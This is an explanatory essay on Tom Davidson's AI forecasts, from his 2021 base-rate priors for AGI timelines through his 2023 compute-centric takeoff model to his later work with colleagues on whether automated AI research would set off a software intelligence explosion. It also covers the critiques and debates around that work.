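# Tom Davidson's move from base-rate priors to models of AI takeoff

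## The 2021 forecast from base rates, and the dates Davidson has given since

Tom Davidson forecasts when artificial intelligence will match human abilities and what will happen around that point. According to his staff biography on Forethought's website, *Tom Davidson*, he has worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, and at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research centre in Oxford. In 2021 he published a forecast that drew on the track record of other ambitious research goals and used almost no information about AI itself. Two years later he published an economic model of AI progress, and since 2025 he has written about AI research that speeds itself up and about how a small group could use AI to seize power.

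Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can perform practically any cognitive task as well as a human professional. AI timelines are forecasts of when AGI, or another stated level of AI, will arrive. In Davidson's 2023 work, takeoff speed is the number of years from when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily take over all of them. An outside view, a term Davidson takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, is a forecast based on the record of similar cases, without a model of how the thing itself works. For example, a householder might estimate how long a new kitchen will take from how long the neighbours' kitchens took.

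### From Laplace's rule to a semi-informative prior

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting that most people treat as the start of the field of AI. Once a year this person learns how many researchers are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asked what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by some later year. He defined AGI slightly more strictly than above, as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

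A standard tool for such questions is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures and no success, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2), as though one had seen one success and one failure before the count began. By the end of 2020 the hermit has counted 64 failed years, so the chance of AGI is one in 66 for 2021 and about 20% by the end of 2036.

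Davidson thought this far too high, because Laplace's rule, applied at Dartmouth in 1956, would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also changes with the length of a trial, rising to 99% if a trial is a month and falling to 83% if it is two years, though the choice of unit shouldn't affect the forecast.

So Davidson kept the form of Laplace's rule but let users choose four settings that it fixes implicitly. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds, or roughly how easy AGI looked before anyone had failed to build it. Laplace's rule sets it at one half. The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower that estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred years pass without success. The estimate for the next year drops to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten,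 and 1/1100 with a tenth of one. Davidson found one virtual success the most reasonable. The start date is the year from which failures count. The last setting is what counts as a trial, which can be a calendar year or a given percentage of growth in research effort or computing power. When someone chooses the four settings from common sense and comparable cases, Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior, meaning a probability to hold before looking at most of the evidence about AI and to revise afterwards.

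The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson had no direct way to measure it, so he looked at four groups of comparable cases. He put the most trust in the first, ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 historical successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because that list leaves out failures, his conservative estimate was a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. His optimistic estimate was 1/50. The second group was technologies that transformed work and society, which are so rare that, if there have been two, the first-trial probability for AGI should be below 1/130. The third was a check against implausibly high estimates. Davidson counted about ten transformative technologies that scientific fields were pursuing in 2020 and expected an average of less than 0.5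 of them to arrive in a decade, which is hard to reconcile with a first-trial probability above 1/100. The fourth group, notable mathematical conjectures, had the best data but was the least similar to AGI. An open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year.

Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

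### The calculation with calendar years

Write the first-trial probability as 1/N and the number of virtual successes as v. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(N + n/v).

With N = 300 and v = 1 this is 1/(300 + n), so the chance that the next year fails is (299 + n)/(300 + n). To get the chance that m years in a row all fail, multiply m such fractions together. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, and what remains is (299 + n)/(299 + n + m). The chance of AGI at some point in those m years is therefore

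m/(299 + n + m).

From 1956 to the end of 2020 there are 64 failed years, and from 2021 to 2036 there are 16 more chances. That gives 16/379, or 4.2%, which is the figure in Davidson's own table. (With N = 2 the same steps give 16/81, Laplace's 20%.)

Sixty-four years of failure to build AGI lower the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concluded that, contrary to a common intuition, the failure so far is not strong evidence that AGI is far away. Within this framework, anyone whose forecast for 2036 is much below 5% must have thought at the outset that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

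The other settings change the estimate less. A start date of 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Varying the first-trial probability across Davidson's preferred range gives 1.5% to 8.9%. A sceptic might start the count in 5000 BC, arguing that people have been trying to hand off their work since the first farms. If every year counts equally, that cuts the chance to 0.22%. Davidson argues that a year in the ancient world contained far less technological progress than a modern one. When he weights years by progress, all the millennia before 1956 amount to 139 modern years, and the chance rises to 3.1%.

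He also addressed the objection that a constant chance per year is unrealistic because AGI may require several steps in sequence. A model with sequential steps gives much lower odds in the early decades. After that, its odds are within a factor of two of those from the simple rule, because someone who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow for the possibility that only one does.

If AGI does not exist at the end of 2026, the calendar-year calculation has 70 failed years behind it and ten chances left, which gives a 10/379 probability of AGI by 2036, or about 2.6%. The calculation treats 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, which lower the annual chance from 1/364 to 1/370. The result would be the same if the field had made no progress in those six years or if it were a month from AGI. Davidson listed this as a weakness at the time, but he expected it to bias the near-term probabilities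 upwards because the systems of 2021 were so far from AGI. Given the progress since, it more plausibly biases them downwards.

### Counting researchers and computing power

Davidson's headline figure is higher than 4% because he did not rely on calendar years alone. He ran the same rule with two other kinds of trial. In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years that people have put into AI. In the other, it is a 1% increase in the compute, meaning the amount of calculation, that goes into developing the largest AI systems. His results for AGI by 2036 were:

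| One trial is | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with a start date of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Doubling a quantity takes about 70 steps of 1%, whether it happens over six months or ten years, so a year of fast growth contains more trials than a year of slow growth. Changing the unit makes no difference by itself, because a smaller trial gets a smaller first-trial probability. The figures rise because Davidson expected both quantities, especially compute, to keep growing quickly after 2020, which would put a disproportionate share of the trials since 1956 between 2020 and 2036.

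Davidson gave each of the three versions a weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He also put 15% on the later start date. Averaging the central column with those weights gives 8.1%, of which compute contributes 4.5 percentage points. (His full calculation also adjusts the weights according to how well each version predicted the failure to build AGI so far.) More than half of the central estimate in 2021 therefore already came from compute, but he had not traced where the growth in compute comes from or what AI can do at each level of it.

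The result was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and about 20% by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%. The low and high ends use different first-trial probabilities and different weights, with compute getting no weight at the low end and 40% at the high end. Davidson said that he chose the weights by intuition. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explainer from a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts his central curve at 10% in about 2044 and at 50% only after 2100. Like the calendar-year figure, the combined figure shrinks as time passes without AGI. Davidson told a reader that if there were still no AGI at the end of 2028, his 8% for 2036 would become about 4%.

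### What Davidson has said about dates

Davidson offered the 8% as a prior to be revised with further evidence. His later remarks about dates take such evidence into account, but most include no number, and they concern several different milestones.

In January 2023 Davidson (2023) wrote in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that "we're unlikely to develop AGI by 2030". He also considered the case in which nobody can train AGI by about 2035, "as I think is likely". In both remarks, AGI meant AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, where "readily" means at a profit and after less than a year spent on engineering and on reorganising work. He listed reasons for expecting AGI sooner than he had a few years earlier, including that AI would help to improve AI, and said that his probability of AGI by 2060 had risen, without giving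 it. These remarks do not show how far he had moved since 2021, because someone who put AGI by 2035 at either 8% or 40% could have written them.

Later in 2023, after OpenAI had released GPT-4, Davidson told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that AGI before 2040 now seemed more likely to him than it used to. He said he had shorter timelines and was "expecting to have it within two decades", or by about 2043. He thought it really likely that by 2030 AI would be either very profitable or a significant help in AI research. Either would bring in so much money or labour that he found it hard to imagine AGI not following by 2040. He added that GPT-4 and the recent pace of improvement had exceeded his predictions, and that the amount of compute he had assumed AGI would need now looked too high.

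This differs greatly from the 2021 curve, which does not reach 50% before 2100. The two are not directly comparable, though, because in 2021 Davidson deliberately left out the kind of evidence that GPT-4 later supplied.

The other dates Davidson gave in the interview are for different milestones. In the scenario that worried him most, AI makes AI researchers perhaps five times as productive "in the next 10 to 15 years, possibly sooner". He called it pretty likely that within 20 years AI would be capable of taking control from humanity.

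In April 2025, in a second interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson discussed seizures of power and changed his milestones to suit that subject. He said AI would surpass the best humans in skills useful for gaining political power, such as weapons design, persuasion and cyber operations, "maybe in the next few years", and would be able to replace the technical staff of a leading AI company "maybe very soon". He gave no date for AGI in his discussion of these threats. The second estimate still hints that he expected faster progress than he had in 2023, when he allowed 10 to 15 years for AI to make a company's researchers five times as productive, which is easier than replacing them outright.

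Davidson gave his nearest dates that summer, in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (17 July 2025). The host asked about the risk of an AI-enabled coup within five years. In the transcript, which appears at The Cognitive Revolution under the title *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson replied that "you really can't rule out a scenario" in which AI research is automated in three years (2028) and superintelligent AI exists in four (2029). He was describing a possibility serious enough to plan for and gave it no probability, so 2028 can't be taken as his median.

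Forethought lists his articles up to 28 October 2026. Those from 2026 are mostly about how AI systems ought to behave, though in one from September he argues that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it. His last dated expectation for AGI itself is from the 2023 interview, and no later probability is on record.

### The argument over what Open Philanthropy believed

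In an online discussion after the takeoff model came out, one commenter complained that funders expected AGI to take two to three times as long as the median safety researcher did. The commenter suspected that funders were giving far too much weight to the semi-informative priors behind the 2021 forecast, and said these had failed "abjectly" to predict AI that could pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough for a judge to take it for a person. The commenter argued that the same base rates should have applied to passing the test, since it had been a goal of the field for about as long as AGI had.

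This criticism of the method has some force. Davidson conceded that his way of setting the inputs would hardly respond to small changes in the target, so it would probably have given a somewhat easier goal about the same probability of a few per cent. When something with a probability of a few per cent happens, forecasts that rated it more likely deserve more weight. How much more depends on the probabilities they gave, and one such surprise doesn't refute the lower estimate. The charge against funders is weaker, because the commenter called this picture of their thinking "very crude" and cited no grant that had depended on the 2021 report.

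Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, started a larger dispute in December 2025. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy of letting badly reasoned, overlong AI timelines control its funding. His main example was a 2020 report by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, which put the median date for transformative AI about 30 years away. He asked for evidence that, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people with shorter timelines had held real power over money or Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He wrote that conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 would not count as a defence. By that standard, Davidson's 8% for the same year would not count either.

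Davidson's 2023 work then became evidence in the dispute. It came out two months after ChatGPT, so a cynic could suspect that Open Philanthropy had held it back until short timelines were respectable. Someone who had worked on the model's engineering replied that Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021. The colleague said he spent the next year adding features, answering feedback and checking robustness, and had a nearly final version well before ChatGPT's release. This is one person's recollection, but it is specific, and two months would have been very little time to produce a report of that size.

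It answers the suspicion about timing but leaves Yudkowsky's main question open, because a spreadsheet on one researcher's computer does not determine where grants go. Another respondent addressed that question directly, writing that many staff at the time had medians under 30 years and that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. If that is right, the published forecasts were a poor guide to how Open Philanthropy spent its money, but the respondent was giving a personal impression, not a count of grants.

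## The 2023 takeoff model: how it works and what it predicts

Davidson's 2021 forecast included growth in computing power without explaining it. His next major forecast, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), modelled where that growth comes from and what AI can do with it. Davidson estimated how long takeoff would last, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate them all. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020, so AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. His median estimate for the length of takeoff was three years, and his median date for full automation was 2043.

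Both figures come from an economic simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI programmed the model and built a website where anyone can change the inputs and rerun it, as Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes.

### What Davidson took from Bio Anchors, and what he changed

The model extends Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report. Cotra estimated how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer) it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, mainly by comparison with the human brain. Nobody knows this number, so her estimate is a probability distribution that covers many orders of magnitude. She assumed that better algorithms reduce the requirement at a steady rate while training runs grow. Transformative AI becomes possible when the largest run meets the requirement.

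Davidson kept the distribution but adjusted it slightly because AGI is harder to achieve. His median for AGI was 1e36 FLOP (a one followed by 36 zeros). His two main changes were to make progress in algorithms and hardware depend on research spending, which rises as AI becomes more valuable, and to have AI do a growing share of the research well before it can do all of it.

Davidson modeled the link between spending and progress using semi-endogenous growth models, in which technology improves through research and each further improvement takes more effort. When he fitted them to past data, he found that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had led to about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys. For software, meaning the algorithms that train AI, each doubling of spending had led to about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, though he called this estimate shaky.

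Davidson was already working with economic growth models when he published his forecast from base rates in 2021. His report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* came out on 25 June that year. The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed it and, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, praised its balance and its use of several growth models. In 2023 Davidson applied economic models to the development of AI itself. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, his simulation builds on papers about automation, including one that Jones co-wrote.

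### From compute to automated work

The central quantity is effective compute, which counts an improvement in algorithms as if it were extra hardware. If new algorithms need half as many operations to reach the same result, effective compute doubles. For the largest training run,

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. To get from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AGI, the effective compute used in training must grow by a factor called the effective FLOP gap. Davidson's best guess for this factor was 10,000, from 1e32 to 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

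Davidson acknowledged that the evidence for four orders of magnitude is weak. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might cross the gap. A comparison with human brains gives about two. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher on average, and if that relationship held over a tenfold increase ("extrapolating heroically", in his words), it would add about 120 points. But this comparison assumes that intelligence lies on a single scale. AI may instead be superb at some tasks and hopeless at others, in which case it could automate the first 20% of tasks long before the rest. Davidson considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

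The model then calculates how much partial automation speeds things up. Suppose AI takes over a share x of all tasks. The people who did them move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1 − x) times as much labour. If AI raises output on its own tasks only enough to match, total output rises by that factor. AI can also do far more of its tasks than people did, which raises output further, until the tasks that still need people limit it.

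Davidson represented this bottleneck with a standard economic formula, the constant elasticity of substitution function. Output is the average over all tasks of y^ρ, raised to the power 1/ρ, where y is the work that goes into a task and ρ sets how easily plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When ρ is negative and AI does unlimited work on its tasks, those tasks drop out of the average. That leaves a share 1 − x of human tasks, each with 1/(1 − x) units of labour, and output comes to (1 − x)^(1/ρ − 1). With his best guess of ρ = −0.5, this is

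1/(1 − x)³.

Automating 20% of all tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64. The same arithmetic applies to research, so AI that does half the work of AI research at least doubles the pace of that research in the short run. The full model adds tasks that only machines and equipment can do, which cap the gains even with unlimited AGI.

The program calculates the compute required for every other level of automation from the requirements for 20% automation and for AGI, and one critic who read the code found an odd consequence. If someone raises the AGI requirement from 1e36 to 1e39 FLOP but leaves the 20% requirement at 1e32, the formula stretches the whole curve, and the compute needed to automate 5% of tasks falls about twelvefold. Large-scale investment then starts about two and a half years earlier, even though the person has learned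 nothing new about the easy tasks.

### Eight years, then five, then three

Davidson began with a toy model in which AI does no work and only human investment drives progress. The largest training run can use a growing share of the world's AI chips, which covers about one of the four orders of magnitude before the share reaches a limit. More spending, better chips and better algorithms cover the other three at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts about eight years.

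The full model includes delays that the toy version leaves out. With these delays, takeoff would last about 12 years if AI did no useful work, but AI's contributions to research and the economy shorten it to about five. Much of the case for a fast takeoff therefore depends on AI's own labour.

To allow for uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from Davidson's ranges. It redrew any combination that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years. Many runs also assumed that AI research is easier to automate than other work, which lowered the median takeoff further, to about three years.

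The table gives the length of takeoff in years, assuming that full automation arrives by 2100. The middle column uses a much lower estimate of the compute AGI needs, and the last column shows Davidson's own probabilities.

| Percentile | Main simulations | Median requirement of 1e31 FLOP | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
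| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

Davidson widened the range of possible takeoff lengths in both directions. He assigned about a 6% chance to a sudden leap in ability near the human level, which a model of smooth progress can't produce. He also expected takeoff to generally last somewhat longer, because developers have to gather data and companies take time to put AI to use.

All these figures describe what AI could do, and its actual use may lag far behind. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the post that introduced the report, Davidson guessed that aligned AI (AI that reliably does what people intend) would take about ten years to go from use in 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. Regulation, caution and resistance from workers would all slow adoption.

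Davidson expected the step from AGI to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to take less than a year unless people chose to go slower. Training a system takes vastly more compute than running one copy of it. A computer that performs 1e36 operations in about four months performs 1e29 a second, enough to run ten trillion copies of an AGI if each needs 1e16 a second. Davidson estimated that only tens of thousands of people worked on software for the most advanced AI. He recognised that slow, expensive experiments could delay the copies' work, but still expected superintelligence within a year of AGI.

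### What moves the date

With the same distribution of compute requirements, the median date for AGI is 2053 in Bio Anchors and 2043 in Davidson's model. In a comparison using single best guesses, work done by AI systems before AGI accounted for about six years of the difference, and faster growth in spending on training accounted for about two.

Changing the requirement moves the date just as far. When Davidson reran the simulations with a median of 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36, the median date moved from 2043 to late 2033. He also ranked this input as the most important for takeoff speed, but the same change shortens the median takeoff by only about a year. The forecast of a takeoff lasting a few years is therefore more robust than any date from the model.

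Some people already thought in 2023 that 1e36 was far too high. Davidson acknowledged in the report that it was "high compared to some" estimates, and later that year he came to think it was too high himself. Entering a different requirement moves the prediction to a different decade, and nothing else in the model, including its detailed economics, provides evidence about which requirement is right.

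In the post, Davidson gave several reasons for his shorter timelines besides AI's help with its own development. He now expected investment to rise quickly once AI could do even about 3% of cognitive work. Algorithms for language models were also improving faster than he had assumed. He had previously worried, as economists often do, that AI able to do 90% of tasks would be held up by the last 10%. By 2023 he thought such AI would accelerate research and attract so much money that AI would soon be able to do the rest.

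His remaining reason was that developers could make up for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer. OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimated that this alone could bring AGI forward by about five years. His argument about thinking time has held up well. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best scores on its index of AI capabilities have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning.

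Davidson also concluded from the model that, if the difficulty of AGI stays fixed, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because a wide gap means that useful AI arrives early and helps with the rest. When he adjusted the settings, making takeoff two years shorter delayed AGI by about three years. The critic who read the code objected that this is true in the model, but that in reality whatever slows takeoff, such as a shortage of good data for the harder tasks, may also delay AGI. The objection seems right, and it limits Davidson's conclusion to cases where little besides the gap changes.

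### Arguments for later dates

In December 2023 a reviewer, encouraged by Davidson, published five arguments for later dates, three of them about the technology and the research behind it. He argued that AI-written text on the internet would degrade the data that AI learns from, and that copyright lawsuits would restrict the rest. He also argued that models like those of 2020 lack common sense and abstract reasoning, and that more compute would not give them these abilities.

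Davidson agreed that leaving out data was a weakness, but replied that synthetic data might be better than random text from the internet. He thought many of the reasoning failures would shrink with scale, though new algorithms might still be necessary. So far the evidence favours him, although data has mattered as much as the reviewer said. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho suggests that better data, much of it synthetic, accounts for most of the recent gains in efficiency.

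The reviewer's third argument was about how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. The model raises research effort to the power 0.7 before adding it to the total, so doubling the effort gives about 60% more progress. The reviewer preferred a power of 0.1, which would give only 7% more. With the other settings at their defaults, that change moves full automation from 2040 to 2045. (The default date of 2040 is earlier than the simulations' median of 2043.) Davidson replied that he had often set the model's growth rates for investment by asking how fast the number of researchers could rise. Those rates therefore left out the rise in salaries that comes with higher spending, which can make extra research money look less productive than extra researchers are. He allowed that his penalty for parallel work might still be too small, but added that if parallel work is that inefficient,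 AGI gains more from running a few copies very fast. The question is still open. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing and recombining work could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI automates research.

On economics, the reviewer argued that automation would raise GDP by less than it does in the model, leaving less money for AI. Davidson accepted that his GDP assumptions were "aggressive and unrealistic", but thought the share of GDP that people invest matters much more. He said it would make a large difference if slow deployment delayed the surge in investment. Finally, the reviewer argued that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, would cause a delay of about 20 months. Davidson did not contest this in his reply, which covered only points of disagreement.

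### The assumptions against the record

The model switches on the surge in investment when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. Davidson called this switch "wake up", and with the default settings it happens in about 2034. He called his treatment of investment "hacky" because it leaves out what companies stand to gain from spending more.

The money came much sooner. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Davidson's assumed rates, most of them for the years after wake-up, look slow beside Epoch AI's latest figures:

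| Quantity | Davidson's assumption | Epoch AI's 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | doubles every 2.5 years, or 2.2 after wake-up | 10 times a year, doubling about every 3.6 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | doubles every 3 years at first | doubles every 1.7 years |
| Spending on AI chips worldwide | doubles every 3 years | doubles about every 1.3 years |

Spending on AI chips must be growing by about 70% a year, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year. Davidson expected the effective compute in the largest training run, which accounts for better algorithms as well as physical compute, to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first. Physical compute alone has grown that fast since 2020.

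The largest discrepancy is in algorithms. Davidson knew that most measurements showed efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he deliberately assumed slower progress for AGI. He noted that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years. Ho's estimate of a tenfold gain per year is a rough best guess, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times, and it includes gains from better data. Even the low end of that interval, a doubling every year, is faster than Davidson assumed.

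This uncertainty makes it very hard to say where AI now stands on Davidson's scale. He assumed that the largest training run to date used 3e24 FLOP, and fivefold annual growth since early 2023 would bring that to a little over 1e27. If algorithms had improved tenfold every year since the end of 2020, effective compute would be about 1e33 FLOP, above the level he set for automating 20% of tasks. At his own rate of algorithmic improvement, it would be below 1e28. The low and high ends of Ho's interval give about 1e29 and 2e37, and the higher figure exceeds Davidson's requirement for AGI.

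Multiplying software by compute may also be a mistake. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales, and their experiments suggest that much of the rest appears only in large training runs. If so, part of what Davidson counted as software progress depends on having more compute.

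### The models that followed

Epoch AI's own model, *GATE* (2025), keeps the link from effective compute to automated tasks but replaces the wake-up switch. Instead, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest in chips, research and everything else to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, with extra costs for expanding computing capacity rapidly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed it, thought it was better than earlier models at showing how money from automation pays for more chip factories. Like Davidson's model, it has no separate input for data.

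Davidson's switch turned on too late, but using a planner creates a different problem. The model's investors know how valuable AI will become, so they spend far more than real ones do. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives the model's ideal AI investment for 2025 as $25 trillion, about a quarter of the world economy. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments, was $500 billion.

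The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved further from Davidson's approach in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolates results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take humans. It no longer derives the compute needed for AGI from the brain. It also separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. It leaves out AI's effects on hardware research and the wider economy, both of which Davidson included.

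Its makers also reviewed the older models. With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model put AGI in 2040. Updated for faster growth in compute and algorithms, it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while *GATE* gives 2034. The structure of Davidson's model was left unchanged, so most of the change since 2023 comes from new inputs.

The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier too. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, wrote most of the description of the framework in Davidson's 2023 post. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had found that AI was progressing faster on long coding tasks than they expected.

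## Whether AI research done by AI would keep accelerating

In the 2023 model, AI speeds up research on both software and chips while companies keep buying more chips. At Forethought, Davidson asked a narrower question about whether progress would keep accelerating if the stock of chips stopped growing once AI could do all the work of AI research. Progress would jump at first, because a huge number of AI systems would join the human researchers. After that, each improvement might come sooner than the last, or progress might slow again.

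In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI writes better algorithms, and the more capable AI that results writes still better ones. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots make more of them. The two chip loops have to wait for factories, but the software loop can run inside existing data centres. The software loop could therefore be the fastest, and the hardest for governments to control, since most proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking chips. Accelerating progress from this loop alone is called a software intelligence explosion.

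### The threshold at r = 1

Daniel Eth and Davidson reduced the question to one number, r, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). r measures the returns to software research as the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much cognitive work, either because each AI needs half the computing power or because each one is more able.

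In their simplest example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. The easy ideas have been used up, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes three, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows down. If it takes four, twice as many as the first time, they need two months again, and the pace stays the same.

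The same reasoning works for any value of r. To double software once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Meanwhile the AI workforce has doubled. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the last. At r = 1 the pace stays constant. At r = 1.2 each doubling is about 11% shorter than the last, and at r = 0.8 it is about 19% longer.

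If the first doubling takes a month and r stays at 1.2, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and an endless series of them would fit into about nine months. In practice r must fall to zero as software approaches the physical limit of what a fixed set of chips can do, but a lot of progress could come first. Progress could be dramatic even if it slows down, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling in one month, software improves about thirtyfold in ten months. They thought this might be similar to a year's progress in 2025 from software, chips and spending combined, except that it would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

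### What past research says about r

The formula doesn't depend on who does the research, so r can be estimated from the human record. The method is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected these central estimates, all but the last from Epoch AI:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimising under simple constraints) | 1.1 |
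| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning games and similar tasks from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles of a standard form | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson considered the estimate for image recognition the most relevant to advanced AI. It ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate is compatible with a fizzle. It uses the number of researchers in the field as a stand-in for research effort. It also covers the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the example with papers concerns the power needed to run one. The figure for algorithms in general comes from dividing 28% annual growth in efficiency by roughly 7% growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson warned readers not to rely on it.

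Eth and Davidson then raised their best guess for r to between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out new abilities and most improvements that developers make after the main training run. They later lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, which researchers in a software intelligence explosion would lack. Since r is a ratio, 1 is the middle of that range. They called an explosion "at least decently likely", but their range alone gives little reason to expect one rather than a fizzle.

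In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025), Davidson and the economist Tom Houlden ran a simulation many times, varying three uncertain inputs: how much software progress speeds up when AI takes over the research, how large r is, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. A year of progress means the amount that software and chips together have recently produced in a year, though in the simulation all of it comes from software.

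The distance to the limits is the most speculative input. The estimate came from asking people how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency, and one of the authors later agreed with a critic that the range should be much wider, with more weight on the most dramatic outcomes. Davidson's colleague James Tillman doubts another method, which estimates the limits from formulas that relate an AI system's performance to its size and training data. Those formulas imply that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years, according to the summary of Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with both men.

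### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers find out what works by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If the stock of chips is fixed, extra researchers may spend much of their time waiting to use them.

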